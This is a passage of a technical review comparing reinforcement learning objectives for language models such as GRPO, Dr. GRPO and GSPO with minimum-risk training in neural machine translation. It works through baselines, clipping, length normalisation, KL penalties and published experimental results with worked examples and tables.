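| GRPO, GSPO | Group mean, then division by 0.294 | 1.36, −1.02, −0.34 | Reward model or checker |
| Dr. GRPO | Group mean | 0.4, −0.3, −0.1 | Checker |
| Minimum-risk training, alpha near zero | Group mean | 0.4α, −0.3α, −0.1α | Metric |

The GRPO row uses the definition in *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which divides the sum of squared deviations by G. Some programs divide by G − 1 instead, which gives advantages of 1.11, −0.83 and −0.28. With either divisor, the advantages in RLOO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and minimum-risk training are in the proportions 4 : −3 : −1, so before any length normalisation, their updates for this one prompt point in the same direction and differ only in size.

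The choice of baseline may matter less than the variety of methods suggests. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant, either 0, so that only correct answers produce an update, or 1, so that only wrong answers do. Both versions reached accuracy comparable to standard GRPO on science questions, although an earlier study of maths had found an advantage in learning from wrong answers alone. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went back to drawing one response per prompt, using 128 prompts and subtracting the batch mean. The result was within 0.5 points of a run with 32 prompts, four responses each and a group mean.

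### Where minimum-risk training and REINFORCE coincide

The last row of the table holds because a small enough alpha brings every candidate's weight close to 1/G. The update then becomes

α × (1/G) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇log P(yᵢ | x)

This update is alpha times the REINFORCE update with the group's mean reward as the baseline. Without the factor of alpha, it is also Dr. GRPO's update on fresh samples.

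At realistic settings the match is close but inexact. If the three outputs have log-probabilities of −20, −40 and −30, and alpha is 0.005, the value that worked best for Shen and colleagues, the weights are 0.350, 0.317 and 0.333. Without the factor of alpha, the coefficients are 0.136, −0.099 and −0.037, compared with 0.133, −0.100 and −0.033 for equal weights.

Longer outputs require a smaller alpha. A language model's worked solution to a maths problem can run to thousands of tokens. If the three outputs have 2,000, 4,000 and 3,000 tokens, with an average log-probability of −0.2 per token, their log-probabilities are −400, −800 and −600. At the same alpha of 0.005, the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the equivalence fails. Alpha would have to be 20 times smaller to restore it.

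The equivalence also requires samples from the current model's unmodified distribution. Weighting samples equally estimates an average over the distribution that produced them, so samples from an older model or at a lower temperature give an average over the wrong distribution. Removing duplicate samples also distorts the average, because it gives too little weight to likely outputs.

The set must not contain an added reference either. Suppose the program adds a reference translation with a reward of 1.0 to the three outputs. The mean reward rises to 0.7, and the deviations become 0.3, −0.4 and −0.2 for the model's own outputs and 0.3 for the reference. The reference's deviation multiplies ∇log P of the reference, which is the gradient of likelihood training. Shen and colleagues added the reference, so their updates combined a policy gradient with a small amount of likelihood training. The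 strength of the likelihood training depended on how far the reference outscored the rest of the set.

Adam and similar optimisers divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels the constant factor of alpha. The factor doesn't cancel if the program adds a second loss, because alpha then sets the relative weight of the two losses.

In 2017, Edunov and colleagues noted two differences between minimum-risk training and REINFORCE as it was then used. Minimum-risk training draws several samples per input, and it uses the average cost of those samples as the baseline for every word instead of a separate baseline. GRPO and RLOO share these features.

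### Dividing by the standard deviation

Minimum-risk training has no equivalent of GRPO's division by σ, which discards the size of the differences in reward. Rewards of 0.60, 0.53 and 0.55 produce the same advantages as 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5, because both the differences between them and σ are a tenth as large. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two samples, only the sign of the difference remains. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives the same result for large groups when a question has just two possible answers. With a metric such as BLEU, a group of near-identical translations with trivially different scores would affect the model as strongly under GRPO as a group with one excellent translation and several bad ones, whereas minimum-risk training keeps the difference in scale.

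When a checker gives only 1 or 0, σ depends on the share of correct answers. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, used this to work out what several methods maximise. Each one climbs the average, over questions, of some increasing function h(p):

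- REINFORCE maximises p itself.
- Rejection sampling, which trains on the correct answers alone and averages over them, comes close to maximising log p.
- GRPO with large groups comes close to maximising 2 arcsin √p.

The third result holds because dividing the gradient of p by √(p(1 − p)) gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. The three methods are easy to compare by the derivative of h, which is the weight each method puts on a small improvement in p.

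| Chance of a correct answer | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 | 10.1 |

GRPO gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this weighting as the source of the "difficulty bias" that Liu and colleagues observed, and confirms that Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, maximises the plain success rate. Minimum-risk training also maximises the plain success rate when it uses near-zero alpha, fresh samples and a 0/1 reward.

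The effect is much weaker in small groups. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that the weight can't exceed √(G − 1) for a group of G samples. With 8 samples, the limit is 2.65, and the paper's formula gives a weight of 1.86 for a question the model answers correctly half the time, so the most extreme questions get only about 1.4 times as much weight. With 64 samples, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the limit is 7.9.

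For a single question, this reweighting changes the length of the average step but not its direction. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when a batch contains several questions, the reweighting can also change the direction of the combined step. Suppose two questions have success rates p of 0.5 and 0.01, and a separate adjustable score controls the odds of success on each. The gradients of p are then 0.25 and 0.0099, so the hard question's update is about 4% as large as the other's. GRPO's weighting changes the updates to 0.5 and 0.099, which raises this ratio to about 20%.

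Researchers disagree on whether this helps. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling over the plain success rate, because a sufficiently flexible model maximises all of these functions in the same way, by putting all its probability on correct answers. They liken the choice to picking between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one varies by task. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as an automatic adjustment of the step size, and the adjustment can be large. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one answer in a group of 8 is correct, leaving out the division shrinks the advantages by nearly a factor of 3, and by up to about 10 in groups of 64 to 128. Comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO at the same learning rate can therefore confuse the effect of the weighting with the effect of smaller steps.

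No choice of h helps when every answer in a group is wrong, because all the advantages are then zero. At a success rate of 0.01, only about 8% of groups of 8 contain a correct answer. The recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) filters out groups that are all correct or all wrong.

### Reusing samples

Generating long responses takes much of the time in reinforcement learning, so developers often sample a large batch, split it into smaller ones, and update the model after each. From the second update on, the samples come from an earlier version of the model. PPO and GRPO account for this with a ratio w for each token, which is the current model's probability of the token divided by the earlier model's. The objective for a token is the smaller of w × A, where A is the advantage, and the same product with w limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε.

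Clipping limits how far a model can move from one batch. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the old model sampled it, and ε is 0.2. If the token's advantage is positive, the update raises its probability until it reaches 0.12. Beyond that the objective is flat, so the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the update lowers the probability until it falls below 0.08. With fresh samples, the ratio of new to old probability is 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect. This applies to *DeepSeekMath*, which made a single update per batch, and to minimum-risk training when the program generates new candidates for each update.

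The reward belongs to the whole response, so the natural correction is the ratio of whole-response probabilities, which is the product of the ratios for each token. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the response becomes about 21,000 times more likely. Zheng, Lin and colleagues conclude in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) that the exact gradient usually can't be used, because whole-response probabilities cover such a large numerical range and have such high variance. The same difficulty arose in minimum-risk training at α = 1, where one translation could outweigh another by hundreds of millions to one.

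Their paper justifies the token-level ratios as an approximation. If each token's ratio is 1 + δ, where δ is small, the product of the ratios is roughly 1 plus the sum of the δs, and token-level methods use the gradient of that sum. For 100 tokens with δ = 0.001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.1. With δ = 0.01, the product is 2.70 but the approximation is only 2, so the method is sound only while the two models stay close.

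Even before the first update, a model can give the same token slightly different probabilities in generation and in training, because developers usually use separate programs for the two, with small numerical differences. Zheng, Lin and colleagues trained a 30-billion-weight model on maths problems with 0/1 rewards, using lower numerical precision for generation than for training. With one update per batch, the most stable method they tried was plain REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline and a correction for this mismatch. Without the correction, training collapsed quickly. The requirement for fresh samples is therefore stricter than it was for translation systems that sampled and trained in one program.

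When each batch was split into two or four parts, training needed clipping to prevent an early collapse. It also needed the model's internal routing to be held fixed. The network was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its components, and an update can change which components a token goes through.

GSPO was the Qwen team's earlier answer to the same instability. Zheng, Liu and colleagues argued that a ratio based on a single sampled token can't correct a distribution and only adds noise, which builds up over long responses. GSPO replaces the token ratios with

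s = (P_new(y) / P_old(y))^(1/|y|)

where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and the program clips whole responses according to it. The limits in their experiment were 0.9997 and 1.0004, against 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. These limits look extremely tight, but for a response of 1,000 tokens they allow the whole-response probability to fall to 0.74 or rise to 1.49 times its old value. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster with the same computing budget.

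That result doesn't establish that the sequence-level ratio caused the improvement. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a model of the same type using GSPO's clipping, with and without the ratio as a weight. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so the benefit in that test probably came from clipping. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that taking the |y|-th root makes the ratio less noisy but no longer an exact correction. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises the all-or-nothing clipping because it discards every token in a response when the average drifts too far, and can miss a large change at a few positions when the average stays within the limits. In a later paper, the Qwen team itself went back to clipping individual tokens and found that this worked well enough.

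### Length normalisation

GSPO's exponent of 1/|y| has a precedent in translation, in the per-token log-probabilities that Edunov and colleagues used instead of alpha. Differentiating such a log-probability puts 1/|y| in front of the output's gradient:

Aᵢ × (1/|yᵢ|) × Σ ∇log P(token), summed over the tokens of yᵢ

GRPO has the same factor, because it averages over the tokens in each response. On fresh samples, where all ratios are 1, GSPO and GRPO therefore have the same gradient. Edunov and colleagues' method also has this gradient, but without the division by σ, if the candidates have similar average log-probabilities per token. In the example with responses of 2,000, 4,000 and 3,000 tokens, this average is −0.2 for all three, so their weights are equal again, but the gradient of the longest response now counts half as much as that of the shortest.

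Liu and colleagues object to this length normalisation because it penalises longer wrong answers less per token. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.5, the penalty per token is 0.005 for one with 100 tokens and 0.0005 for one with 1,000. Among correct answers, shorter ones are reinforced more strongly per token. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO artificially lengthens responses during training, especially incorrect ones, and that Dr. GRPO uses fewer tokens without losing reasoning performance. Zheng, Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their approximation argument, and found that adding length normalisation left training stable but lowered the final performance.

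Hu and colleagues found the opposite in a different setting. FlashREINFORCE averages within each response, and when they switched to averaging over all tokens in the batch, 45.3% of responses reached the length limit after 150 updates. The difference comes from the baseline. Suppose a batch contains a correct answer of 500 tokens and a wrong answer of 1,500 tokens to a different prompt, with advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. If every token counts equally, the wrong answer has three times as much influence, and the update mostly lowers the probability of what the model wrote. Averaging within each response gives the two answers equal influence. A group-mean baseline compares answers to the same prompt, which tend to be closer in length, so Hu and colleagues suggest that GRPO-style methods may be balanced without averaging within each response.

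The bias that Liu and colleagues describe and the imbalance that Hu and colleagues describe both follow from the formulas. Which does more harm depends on how strongly length is related to correctness among outputs that share a baseline. Both would have been less noticeable in the translation studies, because translations of the same sentence usually have similar lengths.

### The KL penalty

A model trained only on a reward can drift from normal language if that raises the reward. Minimum-risk training usually limited this by adding some likelihood training. Edunov and colleagues tried a weighted sum of the risk and the likelihood loss. They also tried choosing one of the two for each example. They used the risk if the model's likelihood loss on that example was no higher than that of a fixed likelihood-trained model, and the likelihood loss otherwise.

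Reinforcement learning of language models has more often used a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over outputs from the current model, of log P(y) − log P_ref(y), where P_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. (This reference is a network, unlike the reference translations above.) PPO subtracts β times this log-ratio from the reward at each token. GRPO subtracts the penalty from the objective separately, which keeps it out of the advantages. For each token it uses the estimate

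P_ref/P − log(P_ref/P) − 1

The estimate of the KL divergence is zero when the current model and the reference model give a token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the current model gives the token probability 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the estimate is 0.19. *DeepSeekMath* set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to 0.04.

Without the penalty, expected reward is highest when all the probability is on the top-scoring output, but with it, the best distribution is proportional to P_ref(y) × exp(r/β). Suppose the reference model gives the three outputs probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the rewards are again 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. At β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities are about 0.46, 0.28 and 0.25, so the model keeps much of the reference model's variety. At β = 0.1, the first output has a probability of about 0.99.

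The likelihood loss keeps the model close to human-written outputs by penalising it for giving them low probability, whereas the KL penalty keeps it close to an earlier version of itself by penalising outputs that version would rarely have produced. The KL penalty requires a second copy of the network but no human text, so it works for prompts that have no reference answer. However, it also discourages the model from correcting the earlier version's mistakes.

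Several recent recipes leave the penalty out. *Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* (2025), which both build on the GRPO variant DAPO, do so to encourage exploration. FlashREINFORCE has no reference model. *DeepSeekMath* says the penalty was originally meant to prevent over-optimisation of a learned reward model. A program that checks the final answer to a maths problem leaves less room for over-optimisation than a network that estimates quality.

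## Experiments comparing metric training with likelihood training

In most experiments on metric training, researchers train a model on reference outputs until it stops improving, continue training it on a metric, and compare the two versions on the same test set. If the second version scores higher, the method has raised the metric, but likelihood training might have achieved the same gain with more updates, more suitable training text or a small change to the decoding search. The result therefore depends heavily on which likelihood-trained model the researchers choose for comparison.

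### The first results on neural translation

Shen and colleagues started from RNNsearch, a recurrent network that writes a translation word by word and uses attention to pick out the relevant source words. The design was standard in 2015 but is very weak compared with current models. They trained on 2.56 million sentence pairs for Chinese–English, 12 million for English–French and 4 million for English–German. The loss was the negative of smoothed sentence-level BLEU.

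| | Likelihood training | Minimum-risk training | Gain in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, validation set | 30.70 | 37.34 | 6.64 |
| English–French, test set | 29.88 | 31.30 | 1.42 |
| English–German, test set | 16.45 | 18.02 | 1.57 |

Shen and colleagues also used the Chinese–English validation set to choose alpha and the number of candidates, which could have inflated the gain measured on it. But the gains on five separate Chinese–English test sets were similar, from 5.2 to 7.2 points.

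Extra training time probably doesn't explain the improvement. During likelihood training, the validation score peaked after about 20 hours and then fell steeply, so more likelihood training would have made the model worse. Minimum-risk training started from the best likelihood-trained model, raised the score sharply within about 30 hours, and then kept improving it slowly.

The starting model left a lot of room for improvement. On the Chinese–English validation set, it scored two points below the 32.74 achieved by Moses, an older phrase-based system tuned with Och's method.

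Shen and colleagues suggested two reasons for the much larger gain in Chinese–English: the Chinese data had four reference translations per sentence instead of one, and Chinese is more distantly related to English than French or German is. Their experiments don't show how much each contributed. BLEU tends to be higher with four references, because an output can match phrases from any of them, so BLEU gains aren't directly comparable across the three rows.

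### Sentence scores and corpus scores

Shen and colleagues tested whether a model scores best on a metric when it is trained on that metric, using two more metrics on the Chinese–English validation set. TER (translation edit rate), where lower is better, is like word error rate but also counts moving a phrase as one edit. NIST is a variant of BLEU that gives more credit for matching rarer phrases.

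| Training loss | BLEU | TER | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 30.48 | 60.85 | 8.26 |
| Sentence-level BLEU | 36.71 | 53.48 | 8.90 |
| Sentence-level TER | 30.14 | 53.83 | 6.02 |
| Sentence-level NIST | 32.32 | 56.85 | 8.90 |

Training on BLEU gave a slightly lower TER than training on TER itself. The TER-trained model also had a lower BLEU and a much lower NIST score than the likelihood-trained one. Shen and colleagues' explanation was that training scored each sentence separately, while the evaluation scored the whole test set at once.

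The two kinds of score can rank models differently. Corpus TER divides the total number of edits by the total number of reference words. Suppose a test set has one reference of 5 words and one of 20.

| | Edits in the short sentence | Edits in the long sentence | Average of sentence scores | Corpus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 (0.40) | 4 (0.20) | 0.30 | 6/25 = 0.24 |
| Model B | 1 (0.20) | 6 (0.30) | 0.25 | 7/25 = 0.28 |

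Model A has the better corpus score, but sentence-level training favors Model B, which has the better average sentence score, because an edit in the short sentence counts four times as much as one in the long sentence. BLEU has a similar problem. Corpus BLEU adds up the matching phrases in all the sentences and applies one brevity penalty to the total length, so a long translation can make up for a short one.

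In *Optimizing Non-Decomposable Evaluation Metrics for Neural Machine Translation*, Shen, Liu and Sun (2017) tested this explanation by bringing the training score closer to the corpus score. Retranslating millions of sentences after every update is impossible, so they scored each candidate together with the model's top translations of the 99 sentences before it. Each candidate's loss was therefore the TER or BLEU of a 100-sentence text in which only the current sentence varied.

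With this change, training on TER gave the lowest TER, 52.84. It also raised that model's BLEU from 30.14 to 35.41, so separate scoring seems to have caused most of the damage in the earlier experiment. Training on BLEU gave a score of 39.52 on all the test sets combined, against 38.08 with sentence-level BLEU and 31.63 with likelihood training. The mismatch therefore lowered the score by 1.44 points, much less than the 6.45 points that minimum-risk training with sentence-level BLEU gained over likelihood training.

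The problem does not arise when a checker gives each answer to a maths question a reward of 1 or 0, because accuracy on a set of questions is the average of those rewards.

### The effect on output length

Likelihood-trained translation models of this period often produced translations that were too short. Every extra word multiplies an output's probability by a number below one, so a search for the most probable output favours stopping early. BLEU penalises short outputs, so training on BLEU can correct their length without otherwise improving the translation.

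In a useful control, Neubig trained seven versions of a recurrent model on two million Japanese–English sentence pairs from scientific papers, and decoded the likelihood-trained versions both normally and with a length bonus. The bonus, which requires no further training, multiplies a candidate's probability by about 2.2 for each word. He also measured RIBES, a metric that mainly scores word order. The averages over the seven versions are as follows:

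| | BLEU | Length relative to the reference | RIBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 23.5 | 90% | 74.7 |
| Likelihood training with length bonus | 25.2 | 100% | 74.5 |
| Minimum-risk training | 26.1 | 98% | 75.7 |

Minimum-risk training raised BLEU by 2.6 points and brought the outputs to nearly the right length without a length bonus. But the bonus alone raised BLEU by 1.6 points, so changing one number in the search could have achieved more than half of the gain. The rest seems to be a different kind of improvement, because minimum-risk training also raised RIBES by a point without training on it, while the length bonus slightly lowered RIBES.

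Shen and colleagues did not compare their method with a length bonus, so part of their gain may also have come from longer outputs. Their training did not fully correct the tendency toward short outputs, though, because both of their models still produced much shorter translations of long Chinese sentences than Moses did.

### A stronger baseline and five sequence losses

Edunov and colleagues compared metric training with a stronger likelihood baseline. They used a convolutional network, which processes neighbouring words together, and trained it on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs from talks. Their baseline also used label smoothing, a version of likelihood training that discourages overconfidence by reserving a little probability for words other than the reference word. The baseline scored 32.23, compared with 29.16 for the best published result on that data.

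Edunov and colleagues then compared risk with four other losses that use a set of scored candidates. "Sequence likelihood" raises the probability of the candidate with the highest BLEU relative to the others. The three margin losses push the model to prefer that candidate by an amount that grows with its lead in BLEU, and differ in which competing candidates they count and how. The researchers mixed every sequence loss with likelihood training and averaged results over five runs.

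| Training loss | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | 31.78 |
| Likelihood with label smoothing | 32.23 |
| Max-margin | 32.55 |
| Multi-margin | 32.59 |
| Sequence likelihood | 32.68 |
| Softmax-margin | 32.71 |
| Risk | 32.84 |

The standard deviation between runs was 0.10 or less, so the 0.61-point gain from risk training is unlikely to be chance. The five sequence losses were within 0.3 points of each other. They all train on the model's own outputs and use a metric to rank them, which appears to matter more than the exact formula. Label smoothing, which needs no generated outputs, improved on plain likelihood training by 0.45 points.

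In a separate experiment with 5 candidates per sentence instead of 16, adding the likelihood loss to risk training improved the score more than risk training had by itself. The baseline scored 32.21, risk alone scored 32.45, and a weighted sum of 30% likelihood loss and 70% risk scored 32.85. Choosing between the two losses at random for each example gave 32.61, and choosing according to how well the model was still doing on likelihood gave 32.79. Mixing the losses probably helped because the renormalised risk, unlike the likelihood loss, does not depend on the candidates' total probability.

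Developers still combine likelihood training with metric training, though usually one after the other. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the TranslateGemma models first went through 200,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, which is likelihood training on chosen examples. They then went through reinforcement learning, with several translation metrics and a general reward model as rewards.

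Edunov and colleagues also trained headline-writing models on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, ROUGE-2 counts the word pairs they share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

| Training loss | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood with label smoothing | 36.53 | 18.10 | 33.93 |
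| Risk, using ROUGE-1 | 36.96 | 17.61 | 34.18 |
| Risk, using ROUGE-2 | 36.65 | 18.32 | 34.07 |
| Risk, using ROUGE-L | 36.70 | 17.88 | 34.29 |

Each metric was highest in the model trained on it. Training on ROUGE-1 lowered ROUGE-2 by half a point, more than it raised ROUGE-1. This makes sense because ROUGE-1 counts matching words in any order. Training on ROUGE-2 raised all three scores, but by less. Even though these metrics are similar, improving one can lower another, so an improvement in the training metric alone is weak evidence of a better headline.

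### Why gains shrink as models improve

Gains in BLEU fell as the starting models got better. The clearest comparisons test a weaker and a stronger model on the same data. Edunov and colleagues provide two. A third compares the results of Shen and colleagues with those in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018), which used the same English–German news articles for testing. Wu, Tian and colleagues trained a Transformer, the kind of network that most language models now use, with REINFORCE and a BLEU reward.

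| Test data | Starting model | BLEU before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English talks | One-layer recurrent network | 23.93 | 2.75 |
| | Convolutional network | 32.23 | 0.61 |
| English–French news | Convolutional network | 40.58 | 0.37 |
| | The same with self-attention | 41.02 | 0.20 |
| English–German news | RNNsearch (Shen and colleagues) | 16.45 | 1.57 |
| | Transformer (Wu and colleagues) | 27.02 | 0.21 |

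The training details differ between the rows, especially in the last pair, but the difference is in the same direction each time. Wu and colleagues found equally small gains on a much larger dataset of 24 million sentence pairs, where BLEU rose by 0.35 for English–Chinese and 0.43 for Chinese–English.

One cause is that weak models have faults that are easy to correct. A model whose sentences are 10% too short can gain a point or two by learning to produce longer ones. Better likelihood training often corrects such faults before metric training starts, so those gains are no longer available.

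The update also gets weaker, because it depends on how much the candidates' scores differ. If a model's candidates have BLEU scores of 0.44, 0.45 and 0.46, the coefficients in the update are about a twentieth as large as they would be with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Many of the remaining differences may also come from choices between equally good wordings, where BLEU mostly measures which one the human translator happened to use.

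When the possible gain is small, other choices, such as the training data, matter as much as the loss. On English–French, Edunov and colleagues' strongest baseline scored 41.02. Risk training on the full data raised it to 41.22, while likelihood training on news commentary alone, which is closer to the test articles, raised it to 41.26. Risk training on news commentary reached 41.47. Comparing only 41.02 with 41.47 would attribute the whole 0.45-point gain to risk training, more than twice the roughly 0.2 points it added on either dataset.

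A model with a higher starting score can still gain more from risk training. In another of Edunov and colleagues' experiments, risk training added 0.33 points to a model first trained with plain likelihood and 0.64 points to one first trained with label smoothing, which had the higher starting score. They think label smoothing helped by leaving the probabilities less concentrated.

### GRPO on a translation model in 2026

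In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) applied GRPO to NLLB-200, a translation model for about 200 languages. Like the models in the early studies, NLLB-200 is an encoder–decoder, in which one part of the network processes the source sentence and another generates the translation. They used versions with 600 million and 1.3 billion weights, froze the original weights, and trained only a small added set.

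Their reward is the average of two scores computed from the source and the output, without a reference translation: LaBSE, which measures how similar the two sentences are in meaning, and COMET-Kiwi, which predicts a human quality rating. For each English sentence, they sampled 12 translations at a temperature of 1.2 and calculated GRPO advantages from the rewards. They made three passes over about 1,000 sentences for each of 13 target languages.

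For comparison, they trained the same added weights to maximize the likelihood of human translations of the same sentences. The evaluation metric was chrF++, which compares short sequences of characters and words with those in a reference translation and was not used in the reward. The table shows gains for the model with 600 million weights.

| Target language | chrF++ before | Likelihood, one pass | Likelihood, three passes | GRPO |
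|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 16.60 | +3.74 | +5.67 | +5.07 |
| Tibetan | 23.37 | +1.43 | +2.85 | +3.01 |
| Basque | 52.69 | +1.10 | +2.48 | +2.93 |
| Arabic | 54.72 | +0.41 | +1.27 | +0.10 |
| Swahili | 60.33 | +1.18 | +2.70 | +1.88 |
| Mean of all 13 | | +1.13 | +2.08 | +1.67 |

GRPO beat one pass of likelihood training in 9 of the 13 languages, but beat three passes only in Basque, Tibetan and Belarusian. Small differences deserve little weight because the paper reports two different Basque starting scores for the same model and test set. The score in its full results, 47.75, is nearly five points lower than the one in this comparison, and the gain is also slightly different.

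The result is still impressive for a method that was given no translations during fine-tuning. Its supervision came from the reward models, which had already been trained on translated text and human ratings. For a language that neither reward model covers, the method would have little to learn from. COMET-Kiwi is already close to useless for Tibetan. When Garcia-Estrada and colleagues gave it sets of six translations of known relative quality, the absolute correlation between its scores and the known ranking was only 0.12, compared with at least 0.81 in every other language.

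On a second test set of news articles, the two methods were about equal, with average gains of 1.08 for GRPO and 1.05 for three passes of likelihood training. But for this test GRPO was trained on 10,000 English news sentences, while the likelihood-trained model was trained only on the original 1,000. The comparison shows what a developer can do with plentiful source text and few translations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal.

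The longer run also showed a weakness of dividing by the standard deviation. In Tibetan, the rewards of the 12 samples for a sentence became almost identical, so the division turned trivial differences into large updates. Without early stopping, the model's chrF++ fell below 2.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that gains tend to be largest where the starting model is weakest, but their correlations don't support this. For the larger model, the rank correlation between starting score and gain is 0.28 over all 13 languages, which is not statistically significant. When they exclude Traditional Chinese, because NLLB-200 is known to confuse it with Simplified Chinese, the correlation is 0.67, meaning that languages with higher starting scores tended to gain more. The larger model also started with a higher score than the smaller one in every language, and gained more in 8 of the 13.

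This is consistent with the BLEU results, since chrF++ scores in Swahili and Japanese depend on the writing system as well as model quality. It also means that a low score in a language is a poor predictor of how much metric training will help there.

The choice of method can also depend on how well the model keeps its other abilities. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) compared likelihood fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Tibetan–Chinese translation. Likelihood fine-tuning scored higher on reference-based metrics but lowered the model's score on a Chinese reading test. Reinforcement learning with a reward for semantic similarity preserved more of the model's Chinese reading ability.

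### Minimum-risk training of a language model on outage reports

Phan and colleagues reported the largest improvement, using 1,000 pairs of original and standardised power-cut reports. The standardised reports are in XML, with named tags marking each piece of information, such as the start time or the number of customers affected. Text accuracy measures how closely the content matches the reference, tag accuracy compares the sequences of tags, and overall accuracy is the average of the two.

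| | Text accuracy | Tag accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.85% | 3.56% | 16.20% |
| After minimum-risk training | 50.73% | 87.17% | 68.95% |

Most of the gain is in the tags. The model hardly ever produced the required structure before training and usually produced it afterwards. The program didn't add the reference to the candidate set, so the model had to learn the structure from its own samples, which earned partial credit under BLEU for each matching phrase. The experiment shows that minimum-risk training can teach a modern language model a strict format on a single consumer graphics card.

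The experiment by Phan and colleagues does not show an advantage over likelihood fine-tuning, because it compares the tuned model only with the untuned one. Every reference contains the correct tags in the correct order, so likelihood training would have raised their probability directly from the first example. It might have matched the 87% result with much less computation. Phan and colleagues also describe using the 1,000 pairs for both fine-tuning and evaluation and mention no held-out set, so some of the improvement could be memorisation.

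An experiment on general instructions illustrates how much the missing comparison can matter. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 prompts, either by likelihood on the reference responses or by GRPO with BLEU against the same references as the reward. A language model graded the trained models' responses on four benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average score |
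|---|---|
| None | 34.3 |
| Likelihood, one pass | 40.0 |
| GRPO with BLEU, one pass | 44.6 |
| Likelihood, same number of updates as GRPO | 45.8 |

GRPO scored 10.3 points higher than the untuned model and 4.6 points higher than one pass of likelihood training. But GRPO generated eight responses to every prompt and made 1,250 updates, about eight times as many as likelihood training made in one pass. When likelihood training was given the same number of updates, it scored 1.2 points higher than GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, likelihood training was a point ahead after just one pass.

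Matching the updates isn't neutral either, because it lets likelihood training see each reference many times and ignores the computation needed to generate GRPO's responses. Chang and colleagues conclude that no strictly fair comparison exists, because the two procedures differ too much. A developer can still ask a narrower question, such as which procedure gives the better model for a fixed amount of computation or for a fixed number of references, and these two questions may have different answers.

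## Experiments comparing beam search and sampling for candidates

Researchers have generated the candidates for metric training either by sampling or by beam search. Beam search of width K extends each partial output with possible next tokens, keeps the K most probable results, and repeats this until the outputs are complete. Experiments have given conflicting results about which method trains the better model.

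### What each choice does to the estimate

An output with probability 0.01 has a 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%, chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples, and a 63% chance in 100. With 16 samples, most updates therefore contain no information about this output. When it does appear, it makes up at least a sixteenth of the set, over six times its probability. These two effects cancel over many updates, so its weight is exactly 0.01 on average. This is why REINFORCE with equally weighted samples is unbiased and why any single update is noisy. Sampling also produces duplicates. An output with probability 0.5 appears about eight times in 16 samples.

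Beam search returns the same list every time for a given model and input, so it never supplies an output outside that list, however good. The listed outputs are all distinct but often differ by only a word or two. Minimum-risk training weights them by their rescaled probabilities because they are not random draws from the model. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) interprets this kind of training in speech recognition as REINFORCE over a finite set of actions, with the list's mean word error rate as the baseline. The gradient then covers only the listed outputs. If a list of 16 outputs holds 30% of the model's probability, the outputs that make up the other 70% contribute nothing to the gradient.

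### Conflicting results in translation

Shen and colleagues chose sampling because it is faster than beam search on GPUs and easier to program. BLEU rose with the number of samples, but going from 100 to 200 usually brought no significant improvement and used more memory. Their results show that sampling works, but they didn't train a version on beam candidates to compare it with.

Edunov and colleagues compared beam search and sampling for generating candidates when translating German–English talks. They trained with a combination of renormalised risk and likelihood, and beam search gave a higher validation BLEU at every candidate set size they tried. They chose 16 beam candidates to balance accuracy and speed.

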